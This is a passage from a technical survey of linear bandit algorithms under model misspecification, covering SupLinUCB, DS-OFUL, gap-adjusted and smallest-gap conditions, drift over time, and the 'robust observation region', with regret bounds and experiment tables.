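where C is a constant, R is the noise level, S bounds the length of θ and r_max is the largest absolute expected reward. (The paper prints ε√(dT) for the middle term, but the proof that follows uses ε√d T.) In this version, SupLinUCB stops comparing actions once all widths are at most α√(d/T). That is a looser limit than 1/√T, but the additional loss is only of order α√(dT) over the whole run.

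The number of actions, K, affects only the first term, through √(log K). For d = 100 and K = 1,000, √(d log K) is about 26, compared with 100 for the factor d in the corralling bound. If log K exceeds d, a different choice of confidence intervals gives a bound of d√T + ε√d T, as Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021) show in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*.

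### Why no level has to match ε

Vial and colleagues found the result surprising because SupLinUCB was meant for a different problem, so they looked for an intuitive explanation. They start with a simpler algorithm that has a single limit h. It explores whenever some action's ‖a‖ is above h, and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. This works well if h is close to ε. If h is much larger, the algorithm stops exploring too early and keeps choosing worse actions than necessary. If h is much smaller, it explores for about 1/h² rounds when 1/ε² would have been enough.

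SupLinUCB in effect runs one such algorithm per level, with h = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A level with a large h does little harm, because it only drops clearly bad actions and leaves the final choice to later levels. A level with a small h may explore for about 4ˢ rounds, but only among actions whose rewards differ by about 2⁻ˢ, apart from the effect of ε. The regret from this exploration is then about 2ˢ, which is at most √T. SupLinUCB therefore doesn't need to identify the right level, whereas a master algorithm has to learn which copy to follow.

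However, the number of levels grows with log T, and so does the bound on the loss per round. Vial and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of levels at about log₂(√d/h), where h is now an error the user is willing to tolerate. For d = 100 and h = 0.01, that is 10 levels for any T. The average loss per round in a long run is then of order √d times the larger of ε and h, up to logarithms of d/h. Memory also stays bounded, because each level stores a limited number of rounds.

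The method extends to problems with H decisions in sequence, where actions also affect what happens next. Ignoring logarithms, the misspecification term for T repetitions is √d H²εT, a factor of √d smaller than in earlier bounds for this model.

### Comparison with corralling

Corralling copies of SquareCB.Lin also handles changing action sets with unknown ε. The two guarantees differ in what they cover.

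| | SupLinUCB | Corralled SquareCB.Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, up to logarithms | √(dT log K) + ε√d T | d√T + ε√d T |
| Action sets | Finite | Finite or infinite |
| Contexts | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance |
| Meaning of ε | Worst deviation in any round | Average over rounds |
| Work per round | A comparison of actions at up to about ½ log₂ T levels | An optimisation problem for the selected copy |

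"Fixed in advance" means that the action sets can be arbitrary but cannot depend on what the learner does. A news site that removes articles after they get few clicks violates this condition. Later action sets would then carry information about the noise in earlier rewards, so the rewards within a level of SupLinUCB would no longer be independent. Zhang and colleagues give each level an ellipsoid like OFUL's, which remains valid in this case but is wider, so the first term of the regret becomes d√T.

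SupLinUCB is easier to compute when the number of actions is moderate, because it needs only least-squares estimates and widths, and at most one level's data changes per round. Corralling has the better guarantee if a few odd visitors cause most of the misspecification, because its ε is an average. Its misspecification term also has no logarithm of T.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested SupLinUCB on a simulated problem with 100 fixed actions, 16 features and a noise standard deviation of 1. Every action's reward deviates from a linear function by 0.02, and the best action is about 0.18 better than the next. The table shows averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds, with standard deviations for the total regret.

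| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 405 ± 77 | 4.9 | 15 seconds |
| LinUCB with the bonus of Lattimore and colleagues | 433 ± 64 | 1.8 | Over 7 hours |
| Robust Linear Bandit | 832 ± 880 | 43 | 13 seconds |
| SupLinUCB | 748 ± 330 | 0 | 32 seconds |

SupLinUCB had nearly twice LinUCB's regret, but it had stopped making mistakes by the end. If LinUCB kept losing reward at its final rate, it would reach SupLinUCB's total after about 69,000 more rounds. SupLinUCB learns slowly because each level has to collect its own data. The deviations are small compared with the gap of 0.18, so LinUCB does not fail badly here, and the experiment is better evidence of SupLinUCB's added regret than of how much protection it gives.

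A second experiment used changing action sets. In each of a million rounds, the learner saw one picture of a cat and one of a dog, each described by 512 features from an image-recognition network, and received a reward of 1 for picking the cat. To control ε, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures for which a linear fit was accurate enough. For ε = 0.01, this left 1,886 of 12,500 cats and 1,905 of 12,500 dogs. SupLinUCB's regret stopped growing when ε was at most 0.1, but at ε = 0.01 it was much higher than LinUCB's. Selecting pictures this way makes the task easier, since it removes the ones a linear model would get wrong.

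### Rewards that drift over time

An algorithm that adapts to unknown ε can also cope with slow changes in the rewards. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* considers rewards that are exactly linear in every round, but with weights θₜ that change. The total drift is

P = Σₜ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖.

The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of length B and restarts SupLinUCB at the beginning of each block, discarding all earlier data. Within a block that starts in round τ, the analysis treats θ_τ as the fixed weights. If features have length at most 1, then

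|⟨a, θₜ⟩ − ⟨a, θ_τ⟩| ≤ ‖θₜ − θ_τ‖ ≤ P_block,

where P_block is the drift within that block. The block is therefore a misspecified linear bandit with ε at most P_block, and its regret is of order √(dB) + √d B P_block, ignoring logarithms. The learner is still compared with the best available action under the current weights in every round. Adding up the T/B blocks gives

T√(d/B) + √d BP.

Shortening the blocks increases the first term because the learner restarts more often, but it reduces the second because the weights drift less within each block. The best block length is about (T/P)^(2/3), which gives regret of order √d T^(2/3) P^(1/3).

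For a million rounds with P = 1, the learner should use 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds. The average drift per block is then 0.01, and for d = 10 each of the two terms is about 32,000. Without restarts, ε could be as large as 1, and the bound would exceed the number of rounds. Earlier methods based on LinUCB had bounds of order T^(3/4) P^(1/4), which are about three times as large in this example, ignoring other factors.

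Setting the block length requires knowing P, but not how the drift is spread over time. If most of the change happens in a few blocks, SupLinUCB has low regret in the others because it adapts to ε, and it doesn't need advance information about which blocks those are. If P is also unknown, another algorithm can choose the block length, but this increases the regret.

No algorithm can improve the dependence on T and P by more than logarithmic factors. The dependence on d and K is less certain. For d = 100 and K = 1,000, the factor multiplying T^(2/3) P^(1/3) is about 56 in the upper bound and 5 in the lower bound, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

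For infinite action sets, the paper restarts corralled SquareCB.Lin instead, with regret of order d√T + d^(5/6) T^(2/3) P^(1/3). This version also allows action sets that depend on earlier rounds, as when an advertiser limits how often a user sees the same ad. It requires the weights to follow a path fixed in advance, so that the drift in a block does not depend on the learner's choices.

The paper leaves open whether infinite action sets require a master algorithm. The argument for SupLinUCB suggests they do not, because if each level uses an ellipsoid, no step relies on the number of actions being finite. But finding the action with the largest width in an infinite set can be computationally hard.

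### Features estimated from data

*Low-Rank Bandits via Tight Two-to-Infinity Singular Subspace Recovery* uses SupLinUCB when the learner starts without features. The expected rewards for m users and n items form a table of low rank r, so r hidden features per user and r per item determine every entry. The learner first recommends items at random for T₁ rounds and estimates the hidden features. It then runs SupLinUCB with d = r(m + n) − r² features per user–item pair.

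Errors in the estimated features make the rewards slightly nonlinear. The resulting ε comes from the product of the user and item errors, so after a random phase of T₁ rounds it falls like 1/T₁, faster than the usual 1/√T₁. A random phase of order √T rounds therefore limits both the regret from that phase and the regret from misspecification to order √T. If the rewards and visits are spread evenly enough and r is small, total regret is of order (m + n)^(3/4) √T. For 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the factor multiplying √T is about 300, compared with 1,000 for running UCB separately for each user.

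## When do small errors near the best action keep regret sublinear?

The worst-case loss of about ε√d per round arises only when the deviations are large enough, compared with the suboptimality gaps, to hide the best action. This cannot happen if each action's deviation is at most a small fraction of its own gap, or if ε is well below the smallest gap divided by √d. In either case, some algorithms have regret of order √T or even bounded regret, although the rewards are not linear.

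### Errors proportional to the gap

Write gap(a) for the suboptimality gap of action a. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, introduced gap-adjusted misspecification, which requires some θ with

|Δ(a)| ≤ ρ · gap(a) for every action a,

where ρ is a number below 1. (It is unrelated to the design ρ(a) in phased elimination.) The best action has a gap of zero, so its deviation must be zero too. Bad actions can deviate more.

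| Article | True click rate | Linear value | Gap | Size of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 5.00% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4.8% | 4.78% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| C | 1.0% | 1.40% | 4.0 points | 0.40 points |

Here ρ is 0.1. The largest deviation is twice the gap between A and B, so it could reverse their order if it affected either of them, but it occurs at C and leaves their order unchanged.

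The condition guarantees that the linear approximation has the same best action as the true rewards. The linear value of an action is at most its true reward plus ρ · gap(a), which equals the best reward minus (1 − ρ) · gap(a). The earlier two-action problem, with features 1 and 2 and rewards −1 and −0.5, fails the condition. Action 2 is the best action, so the condition requires fitting it exactly, which means θ must be −0.25. The prediction for action 1 is then −0.25, and its error of 0.75 is larger than the gap of 0.5.

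A weaker version of the condition allows all linear values to be off by the same constant, so only the differences between actions need to be approximately right. Liu, Yin and Wang handle this version by giving every action an extra feature equal to 1, which raises d by one. This also fixes the two-action problem because, with x as the original feature, −1.5 + 0.5x gives both rewards exactly.

### How LinUCB limits its own errors

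Under this condition, LinUCB observes large deviations only when it takes bad actions. As it learns to avoid those actions, its data become more nearly linear. Liu, Yin and Wang turn this into a proof that LinUCB has regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, if

ρ < 1 / ( 8d √log(1 + T/d) ),

when features, weights and noise all have size 1. LinUCB needs a larger constant in β but does not need to know ρ.

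The argument is self-bounding, meaning that it bounds the regret caused by deviations in terms of the regret itself. Let rₜ be the expected loss in round t, so that |Δ(aₜ)| ≤ ρrₜ. If θ lies in the confidence ellipsoid, the usual optimism argument shows that the linear value of aₜ is at most 2β‖aₜ‖ below that of the best action. The best action has no deviation, so

rₜ ≤ 2β‖aₜ‖ + ρrₜ, and therefore rₜ ≤ 2β‖aₜ‖ / (1 − ρ).

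This is the ordinary bound with an extra factor of 1/(1 − ρ).

It remains to show that θ stays in the ellipsoid, which is where LinUCB fails in general. Suppose it has done so up to round t. The deviations so far have moved the least-squares estimate, measured in the ellipsoid's own norm, by at most

√d · √( Σₛ Δ(aₛ)² ) ≤ ρ√d · √( Σₛ rₛ² ).

Each rₛ is at most 2β‖aₛ‖/(1 − ρ), and the squared bonuses add up to at most about 2d log(1 + T/d). The movement is therefore at most

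ρ · d · β √( 8 log(1 + T/d) ) / (1 − ρ).

When ρ is below the limit, this movement is little more than a third of β. A β that is a constant factor larger than usual is enough to cover both the noise and the deviations, so θ is still in the ellipsoid in the next round. If ρ were too large, the movement could exceed β, and β would have to grow exponentially with the number of rounds to keep θ inside.

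The first factor of √d in this calculation is unnecessary, because the movement is at most √(Σ Δ(aₛ)²) by the same inequality that gave the earlier ε√t‖b‖ bound on prediction shifts. Without this factor, the same proof works for ρ up to about 1/(8√(d log(1 + T/d))).

Both limits are strict. With ten features and a trillion rounds, Liu, Yin and Wang's theorem requires ρ below 0.0025. They conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases because 1/√log T is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but this leaves out the factor 8d. Their one-feature example of the definition has a ρ of 0.7, far above the theorem's limit. In their simulation, also with one feature, LinUCB's regret stayed flat for 100 rounds after ten random rounds, which is weak evidence about problems with many features.

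### Why elimination tolerates larger errors

With phased elimination, the allowed size of ρ no longer depends on T. Two papers proved this independently, using slightly different versions of the algorithm. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* allows ρ up to 1/(16√d), and *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) allows ρ up to 1/(64√d). Both versions have regret of order √(dT log K), up to logarithms of T.

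Under the gap-adjusted condition, deviations shrink as the algorithm drops bad actions, whereas under a uniform error they can be as large in the last phase as in the first. Suppose the largest gap among the remaining actions is h, and ρ = 1/(64√d).

1. No remaining action deviates by more than ρh. With a near-optimal design, the deviations shift any prediction by at most 2√d · ρh, which is h/32.
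2. The phase is long enough that noise adds at most another h/32. Every prediction is then within h/16 of its linear value.
3. The algorithm drops actions whose predictions are more than about 0.28h below the highest. The best action survives, because errors can put it at most about 0.14h below.
4. Any other survivor has a gap of at most about 0.41h, so the largest gap has more than halved.

The next phase takes four times as many samples, which halves the noise, and the argument repeats. The algorithm never uses ρ.

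The table compares the limits for d = 10 and a million rounds.

| Method | Largest ρ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, published proof | 1/(8d√log(1 + T/d)) | 0.004 |
| LinUCB without the extra √d | 1/(8√(d log(1 + T/d))) | 0.012 |
| Phased elimination | 1/(16√d) | 0.020 |

With ρ = 0.02, an article whose click rate is one percentage point below the best may deviate from the linear model by only 0.02 points. None of these guarantees covers the three-article example, where ρ = 0.1, even with a single feature.

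If there is also a smallest positive gap g, elimination incurs no further regret once it has dropped every suboptimal action, so its total regret is of order d log(KT)/g. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* also covers errors that do not vanish at the best action. If |Δ(a)| is at most ρ · gap(a) + ε, and the learner knows ε and raises the elimination threshold accordingly, regret is of order √(dT log(KT)) + ε√d T. This ε can be much smaller than the worst deviation over all actions, because it only has to cover the part of each action's error that exceeds ρ · gap(a).

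### How large ρ can be

Liu, Yin and Wang conjectured that some algorithm could achieve regret of order √T/(1 − ρ) for every ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues disproved this using the hidden-action problem from the worst-case lower bound. In that problem, the hidden action has reward δ, all others have reward 0, and the features are nearly orthogonal. The hidden action fits the linear model exactly. Every other action has a gap of δ and deviates from the model by at most γδ, where γ is the largest inner product between two feature vectors. The problem therefore meets the gap-adjusted condition with ρ = γ.

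With 3T actions, the learner can't try more than a third of them. It loses δ in about five sixths of the rounds on average, so regret is linear. Such features exist when

ρ ≥ √( 8 log(3T) / (d − 1) ).

The largest tolerable ρ is therefore of order 1/√d, up to a factor of √(log T), but the constants leave a wide gap between the two results. With a million rounds and d = 1,001, elimination's guarantee ends at ρ = 0.002 and the lower bound applies only from 0.35. With 120 features or fewer, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the lower bound rules out nothing. The lower bound also requires more actions than rounds, since otherwise a learner could find the hidden action by trying them all.

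### Errors much smaller than the smallest gap

The second condition keeps the uniform bound ε on deviations from the linear model and compares it with g, the smallest positive gap over all rounds and actions. The best action may now deviate from the model, and the action set may change between rounds. However, the limit on deviation is the same for very bad actions as for good ones.

A threshold of about g/√d should matter because the loss in any round is either zero or at least g. Robust algorithms can guarantee a loss of about ε√d per round once the extra loss from learning has faded. If ε√d is clearly below g, the loss must be zero.

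To turn this into a regret bound, Zhang and colleagues modify LinUCB so that its regression uses only informative rounds. They call the modified algorithm DS-OFUL, where DS stands for "data selection."

1. It computes the least-squares estimate and the matrix G from the stored rounds only.
2. It takes the action with the highest ⟨a, θ̂⟩ + β‖a‖, as LinUCB does.
3. It stores the round if ‖aₜ‖ is at least a threshold Γ, and otherwise discards the observation.

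As within a level of SupLinUCB, the threshold limits the number of stored rounds, n, to order d/Γ², up to logarithmic factors, no matter how long the algorithm runs. The deviations therefore shift the prediction for any action with ‖a‖ below Γ by at most about ε√d.

In a round that DS-OFUL does not store, the loss is at most about 2ε + 2βΓ. Since β is of order √d, choosing Γ of order g/√d makes this smaller than g, provided that ε is also below g/√d by a sufficient margin. The algorithm must then have taken the best action. All regret comes from the n stored rounds, where the usual argument gives a total of order

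β · √n · √d ≈ √d · (√d/Γ) · √d ≈ d²/g,

ignoring logarithms of d and 1/g.

This bound does not grow with T. It holds with probability 1 − δ for a fixed δ, and when it fails, regret may be linear in T. Bounding expected regret requires δ to be about 1/T, which brings back a factor of log T. The resulting bound has the same order as LinUCB's bound of d² log T/g for exactly linear rewards. For short runs, the ordinary bound of d√T is smaller. With d = 100 and g = 0.01, d²/g is a million, and d√T reaches that only after 100 million rounds.

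### SupLinUCB without knowing the gap

DS-OFUL needs g to set Γ. Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB, which keeps separate data for levels of increasing precision, has regret of the same order without g. In their version, level s stores a round when some action's ‖a‖ is at least 2⁻ˢ, so each level resembles DS-OFUL with Γ = 2⁻ˢ.

The actions that reach level s have gaps of at most about

√d · 2⁻ˢ + sε√d.

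The first term halves at each level. If ε is small enough, the sum falls below g after about log₂(√d/g) levels, ignoring constants. From that level on, only the best actions remain, so exploring among them adds no regret.

The earlier levels cause all the regret. Level s stores about d · 4ˢ rounds, each with a loss of about √d · 2⁻ˢ, so it contributes about d√d · 2ˢ. The last of these levels, where 2ˢ is about √d/g, dominates the sum and again gives d²/g. SupLinUCB has to learn all the coarser levels first, whereas DS-OFUL can start with the right threshold. But SupLinUCB keeps its general guarantee, with the term ε√d T, when ε is too large for this argument.

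### Above the threshold

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for problems whose smallest gap is g, if

ε ≥ 3g √( 8 log K / (d − 1) ).

The lower bound uses a hidden-action problem in which one action has reward g, another may have reward 2g, and the rest have reward 0. Even without noise, a learner receives, in expectation, about K/6 zero rewards before it finds a nonzero one, so regret is at least of order gT for T up to about K/6.

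In much longer runs, the lower bound on regret is of order (K log T)/g. To rule out a reward of 2g, the learner must try each of the K actions about (log T)/g² times, and each try adds about g to the regret. UCB achieves regret of this order without using features. Learning is therefore still possible above the threshold, but in the worst case the features no longer help.

The upper and lower thresholds depend on d and g in the same way, apart from logarithms, but their values are far apart. For K = 10,000 and d = 1,001, the lower bound starts at ε = 0.81g, while g/√d is 0.03g. The constants and logarithms in the guarantees for DS-OFUL and SupLinUCB make their limits on ε much smaller still.

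These results are consistent with the worst-case bound of order ε√d per round. The problems behind that bound have a gap of about ε√d/√(8 log K), so ε is larger than the gap divided by √d, and both conditions exclude them. The conditions also exclude Ghosh and colleagues' problem with a single deviating article, because its deviation is as large as the gap. Guarantees that assume only a uniform ε have to cover such problems, so they include a term proportional to T.

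### Experiments with DS-OFUL

Zhang and colleagues tested DS-OFUL on the same simulated problem as SupLinUCB, where d = 16, ε = 0.02 and g is about 0.18. Setting Γ to zero gives LinUCB. The results are again averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Γ | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LinUCB) | 405 ± 77 | 4.9 | 15 seconds |
| 0.02 | 327 ± 68 | 0 | 9 seconds |
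| 0.05 | 236 ± 40 | 0 | 6 seconds |
| 0.08 | 412 ± 567 | 22 | 6 seconds |
| 0.13 | 1,790 ± 1,919 | 174 | 6 seconds |

The best threshold, Γ = 0.05, is close to g/√d = 0.045, as the theory suggests. DS-OFUL also had much lower regret than SupLinUCB, whose regret averaged 748. If the threshold is too large, DS-OFUL stops storing data before it can identify the best action. At Γ = 0.13, its regret was still growing by 0.17 per round at the end, and results varied widely between runs. Setting the threshold from an overestimate of the gap can therefore lead to much higher regret than using plain LinUCB.

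The theorem does not cover this experiment because, with δ = 0.01, it requires ε below about 0.00007, 300 times smaller than the ε used. Its regret bound is also in the billions. The experiment supports choosing Γ in proportion to g/√d, but the proven constants are not useful in practice here.

In the experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, the gap g is always 1 because one choice earns 1 and the other earns 0. With d = 512 features, g/√d is about 0.044. For ε = 0.01, DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 eventually had lower regret than LinUCB in a run of a million rounds. For ε = 0.5, no choice of Γ gave results close to those for small ε.

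Zhang and colleagues reached these values of ε only by removing pictures. Of the original 25,000, 83% were within 0.5 of the fit, 26% within 0.1 and 19% within 0.05. So the condition is far from true for the full data, at least with this fit, even though the gap is as large as it can be. Yet among the 83%, the linear fit gives each cat at least 0.5 and each dog at most 0.5, so it ranks every pair correctly. A small ε is therefore sufficient but not necessary for good choices.

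### Are the conditions realistic?

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that the gap-adjusted condition could hold where people have modelled near-optimal behaviour carefully and paid less attention to bad options. The condition requires an exact fit at the best action, which many choices of θ achieve if there is only one best action and its features are not all zero. Actions that are nearly as good are harder to fit. If the second-best article's click rate is 0.01 percentage points below the best, then for ρ = 0.02 its linear value must be accurate to within 0.0002 percentage points.

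The condition also restricts where the best action can be. A nonconstant linear function has its maximum on the edge of the action set, and the condition requires the true rewards to have theirs in the same place. Suppose the action is a price and the only features are the price and a constant. If revenue peaks at a medium price, no ρ below 1 satisfies even the weaker version of the condition. Adding the square of the price as a feature could solve this.

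The smallest-gap condition is especially hard to meet with many actions. If the click rates of 100,000 articles are evenly spread between 0 and 5%, articles with adjacent rates differ by 0.0000005. With d = 100, ε would have to be well below 0.00000005, and the bound d²/g would be 20 billion. In a contextual problem, a single visitor who likes two articles almost equally makes g tiny, although confusing those two articles would add almost no regret. The condition is more plausible with a few clearly different actions, such as treatments, but UCB may then be good enough.

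A learner cannot generally confirm either condition from its own data, because doing so requires the best reward and the deviations of all actions, including those it has hardly tried. If there were few enough actions to measure them all accurately, the learner would no longer need the linear model. It can sometimes detect that a condition is false. For example, the gap-adjusted condition fails if an action has the same features as the best one but a clearly lower reward.

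The choice of algorithm therefore depends partly on what happens if the condition fails. Phased elimination for fixed action sets and SupLinUCB for changing ones need neither ρ nor g. Once they have learned, their loss per round is still at most of order ε√d, up to logarithmic factors. LinUCB has no such guarantee, and DS-OFUL depends on a good guess of the gap.

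## When does a badly wrong model still pick the right action?

LinUCB can learn to take the best action even when a linear model's reward estimates are badly wrong, as long as every fit to the data ranks that action first. Debangshu Banerjee and Aditya Gopalan proved this in *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (first posted in 2023, published at AISTATS 2026). Their condition puts no limit on ε, which can be several times larger than the suboptimality gap. But a learner cannot confirm the condition without knowing the rewards.

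### Two actions with large errors

Suppose two actions have one feature, equal to 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, and expected rewards of 20 and 3. A linear model with weight θ predicts 3θ and θ, so it ranks action 1 first whenever θ is positive. After n₁ plays of action 1 and n₂ plays of action 2, the least-squares estimate, ignoring noise, is

θ̂ = (60n₁ + 3n₂) / (9n₁ + n₂).

The estimate is a weighted average of 20/3 ≈ 6.7, which fits action 1 exactly, and 3, which fits action 2 exactly. It is therefore positive for any mix of plays, so action 1 always ranks first. The best uniform fit is θ = 5.75, which gives ε = 2.75, well below the gap of 17.

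If the reward of action 2 rises to 18, the estimate lies between 6.7 and 18, so action 1 still ranks first. The best uniform fit is θ = 9.5, which predicts 28.5 and 9.5, so ε is 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2. A learner that settles on action 1 will predict only 6.7 for action 2, but this error causes no regret because action 1 is better.

Liu, Yin and Wang had a similar intuition, that estimates only need to separate good actions from bad ones. But their gap-adjusted condition excludes this problem, because it requires an exact fit to action 1, and that fit leaves an error of 11.3 at action 2. In the earlier two-action problem where LinUCB fails, every fit ranks the worse action first.

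### The robust observation region

For a sampling mix p, which gives each action a a share p(a) of the plays, let θ_p be the least-squares fit to the true expected rewards with these shares as weights. A problem belongs to the robust observation region if it has a unique best action a\* and

⟨a\*, θ_p⟩ > ⟨a, θ_p⟩

for every other action a and every mix p that determines all the weights. In the two-action example, the region consists of the rewards with μ(1) > μ(2) > 0, where action 1 is best, and those with μ(1) < μ(2) < 0, where action 2 is best.

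Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number scales ε without changing any ranking, so the region contains problems with arbitrarily large ε. It also contains every exactly linear problem with a unique best action, because all mixes then give the same θ. The earlier condition of Gopalan and colleagues, which limits the sum of squared deviations, is a special case.

### Checking every mix with a finite test

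Banerjee and Gopalan show that a finite test can determine whether a problem is in the region, even though there are infinitely many sampling mixes. For each set S of d actions with linearly independent features, the test computes the weights θ_S that fit their expected rewards exactly. The problem is in the region if and only if every θ_S ranks a\* first.

The test relies on a result that Anders Forsgren published in 1996. Let A_S be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the actions in S. Then any weighted least-squares fit is an average of the exact fits,

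θ_p = Σ_S w_S θ_S,

where w_S is proportional to det(A_S)² times the product of the shares p(a) of the actions in S. In geometric terms, θ_p lies in the convex hull of the exact fits. The predicted lead of a\* over another action, ⟨a\* − a, θ⟩, is linear in θ. If the lead is positive for every exact fit, it is therefore positive for any average of them. Conversely, a learner that samples only the actions in S obtains θ_S itself, so none of the checks is redundant by definition.

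For example, take the features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1), which Banerjee and Gopalan use in their experiments, and let the rewards be 6, 7 and 6. The table shows the three exact fits.

| Actions fitted | Weights | Prediction for action 1 | Prediction for action 2 | Prediction for action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (−4.5, 5) | 6 | 7 | −4 |
| 1 and 3 | (3, 0) | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | (3.83, −1.67) | 2.67 | 7 | 6 |

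Action 2 ranks first in every row, so the problem is in the region, although ε is 1.67 and the gap is only 1.

If the reward of action 1 falls to 2, ε drops to 0.33, but the problem is no longer in the region. The fit to actions 1 and 2 then predicts 8 for action 3, more than the 7 it predicts for action 2. This need not cause lasting harm because, ignoring noise, action 3 ranks first only while it has fewer than a ninth as many plays as action 1, so a learner that plays it will soon correct the ranking. The condition is sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary, because it also covers mixes of plays that a learner would never stay with.

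The number of sets to check can be as large as K!/(d!(K − d)!), which is 15,504 when K = 20 and d = 5, and about 17 trillion when K = 100 and d = 10.

### Regret of epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy is simpler than LinUCB. Here, it takes a uniformly random action with probability 1/√t in round t, and otherwise the action with the highest predicted reward. For problems in the robust region, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that its regret is of order g_max√T, where g_max is the largest suboptimality gap. The misspecification level does not appear in this bound.

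The random choices take about 2√T rounds, which accounts for the √T. They also ensure the learner keeps sampling every action. Once each action's average reward is close enough to its expected reward, the averages define a problem in the robust region, and the least-squares fit ranks the best action first.

"Close enough" means within δ, where δ is an amount by which every reward could change without the problem leaving the region. The theorem assumes that some δ > 0 exists, meaning the problem is an interior point of the region. This is always true for linear models because the test consists of finitely many strict inequalities, but δ can be tiny. By round t, each action has had about 2√t/K random plays, so the proof guarantees reliable averages only after on the order of K²/δ⁴ rounds. With K = 100 and δ = 0.1, that is about 100 million rounds.

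Problems with larger gaps do not always have a larger δ, although Banerjee and Gopalan suggest that they do. In the two-action example, rewards of 20 and 3 allow a δ of 3, while rewards of 20 and 10 allow a δ of 5 despite the smaller gap.

### Regret of LinUCB

The regret guarantee for LinUCB is of order d√T, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. The algorithm must first take d actions with linearly independent features, so that the data always determine all the weights. It then runs as usual, with no correction for misspecification.

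The standard proof needs a fixed θ that stays in the confidence ellipsoid, and under misspecification such a θ may not exist. Banerjee and Gopalan instead use a parameter that changes each round, θₜ, which is the fit to the noiseless rewards of the actions LinUCB has taken so far. LinUCB's actual estimate differs from θₜ only because of noise, so with high probability the ellipsoid contains θₜ in every round.

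Let h be the smallest lead that any exact fit gives the best action over another action. The lead under θₜ is then at least h. By the usual optimism argument, it is also at most 2β‖aₜ‖ over the action LinUCB takes. In any round with a wrong choice, therefore,

h ≤ 2β‖aₜ‖.

The bonuses ‖aₜ‖ add up to order √(dT), ignoring logarithms, and β is of order √d. LinUCB therefore makes at most about d√T/h wrong choices, and its regret is of order (g_max/h) · d√T.

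The same inequality gives a stronger bound. In each round with a wrong choice, 2β‖aₜ‖/h is at least 1, so its square is too. Since the squared bonuses add up to order d log T, the number of wrong choices is at most of order (d log T/h)². Banerjee and Gopalan mention that a logarithmic bound is possible and leave the derivation to the reader.

A larger ε can even make the problem easier. Changing the rewards from 20 and 3 to 20 and 18 increases ε, but it also raises h from 6 to 13.3, even though the true gap falls from 17 to 2. The larger h gives LinUCB a smaller bound on its number of wrong choices.

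LinUCB normally uses regularised least squares instead of forced exploration. The guarantee then holds if λ is large enough and the problem passes a test that also checks exact fits to fewer than d actions, with the remaining weights set to zero. The example with rewards 6, 7 and 6 also passes this test.

### Changing contexts

The result extends to contextual problems with finitely many contexts, each with a positive probability of occurring in every round. The same weight vector applies to all contexts, so the test uses every set of d context–action pairs with linearly independent features. For each set, the weights that fit its rewards exactly must rank the best action first in every context. If they do, epsilon-greedy has regret of order √T, and LinUCB has regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors.

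This condition is hard to meet. In one example in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, the actions in a context have features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). The second action lies halfway between the other two, so in any linear model its predicted reward is the average of theirs. It can never rank strictly first, so the region contains no problem in which it is the best action. The earlier contextual example in which LinUCB fails also violates the condition, because a fit to the two actions from the first half ranks (0, 0) above (2, 1).

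Rare contexts slow down epsilon-greedy. If a context occurs with probability q, the number of rounds the proof requires to estimate its rewards grows like 1/q². This factor is 10,000 for a type of visitor who makes up 1% of the traffic.

The 2024 version of the paper also covers sequences of decisions in which a fixed policy collects the data. The fitted model then has to rank actions correctly only under that policy's sampling mix.

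### Experiments

The 2024 version of *Bad Values but Good Behavior* simulates epsilon-greedy with the three actions from the table. Banerjee and Gopalan drew ten problems from the part of the region where action 2 is best and ran each ten times. Regret grew sublinearly and depended more on the largest gap than on ε. A problem with ε = 9.02 and a largest gap of 12.07 had lower regret than one with ε = 0.23 and a largest gap of 50.69. In the first problem, ε was also larger than the smallest gap, 4.83. Experiments with two contexts gave similar results.

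These simulations agree with the theorem but test it only weakly. All the problems were inside the region, and random exploration loses more reward when the gaps are larger, whether or not the model is right. The experiments did not include LinUCB or real data.

### Related results on ranking

A similar result holds for policy gradient methods, which gradually shift probability towards actions with higher rewards. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the rewards are known exactly. One such method, natural policy gradient, repeatedly adds a multiple of the same least-squares fit to its weights. The fit counts all actions equally, and the method finds the best action if and only if the fit ranks that action first.

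Two of their examples have four actions with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and differ only in which of the first two actions has which features. The fit's total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) is 14.2 in the first example and 14.6 in the second. In the first, the fit predicts rewards of 4.4, −0.8, −2.2 and 1.6, and the method finds the best action. In the second, it predicts −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, and the method settles on action 2.

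This is not enough for a bandit learner, because it samples some actions more often than others. In the first example, a model fit only to actions 2 and 3 ranks action 2 first, so the problem is outside the robust region, even though natural policy gradient solves it.

Dai and colleagues find a comparable case for Thompson sampling with two wrong models. If one model fits the data better than the other for every action, the learner eventually becomes certain of that model. Regret is then sublinear if the action with the highest predicted reward under that model is truly the best, no matter how inaccurate the predictions are. Banerjee and Gopalan expect that their condition would also allow an analysis of Thompson sampling in linear bandits.

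### How common are such problems?

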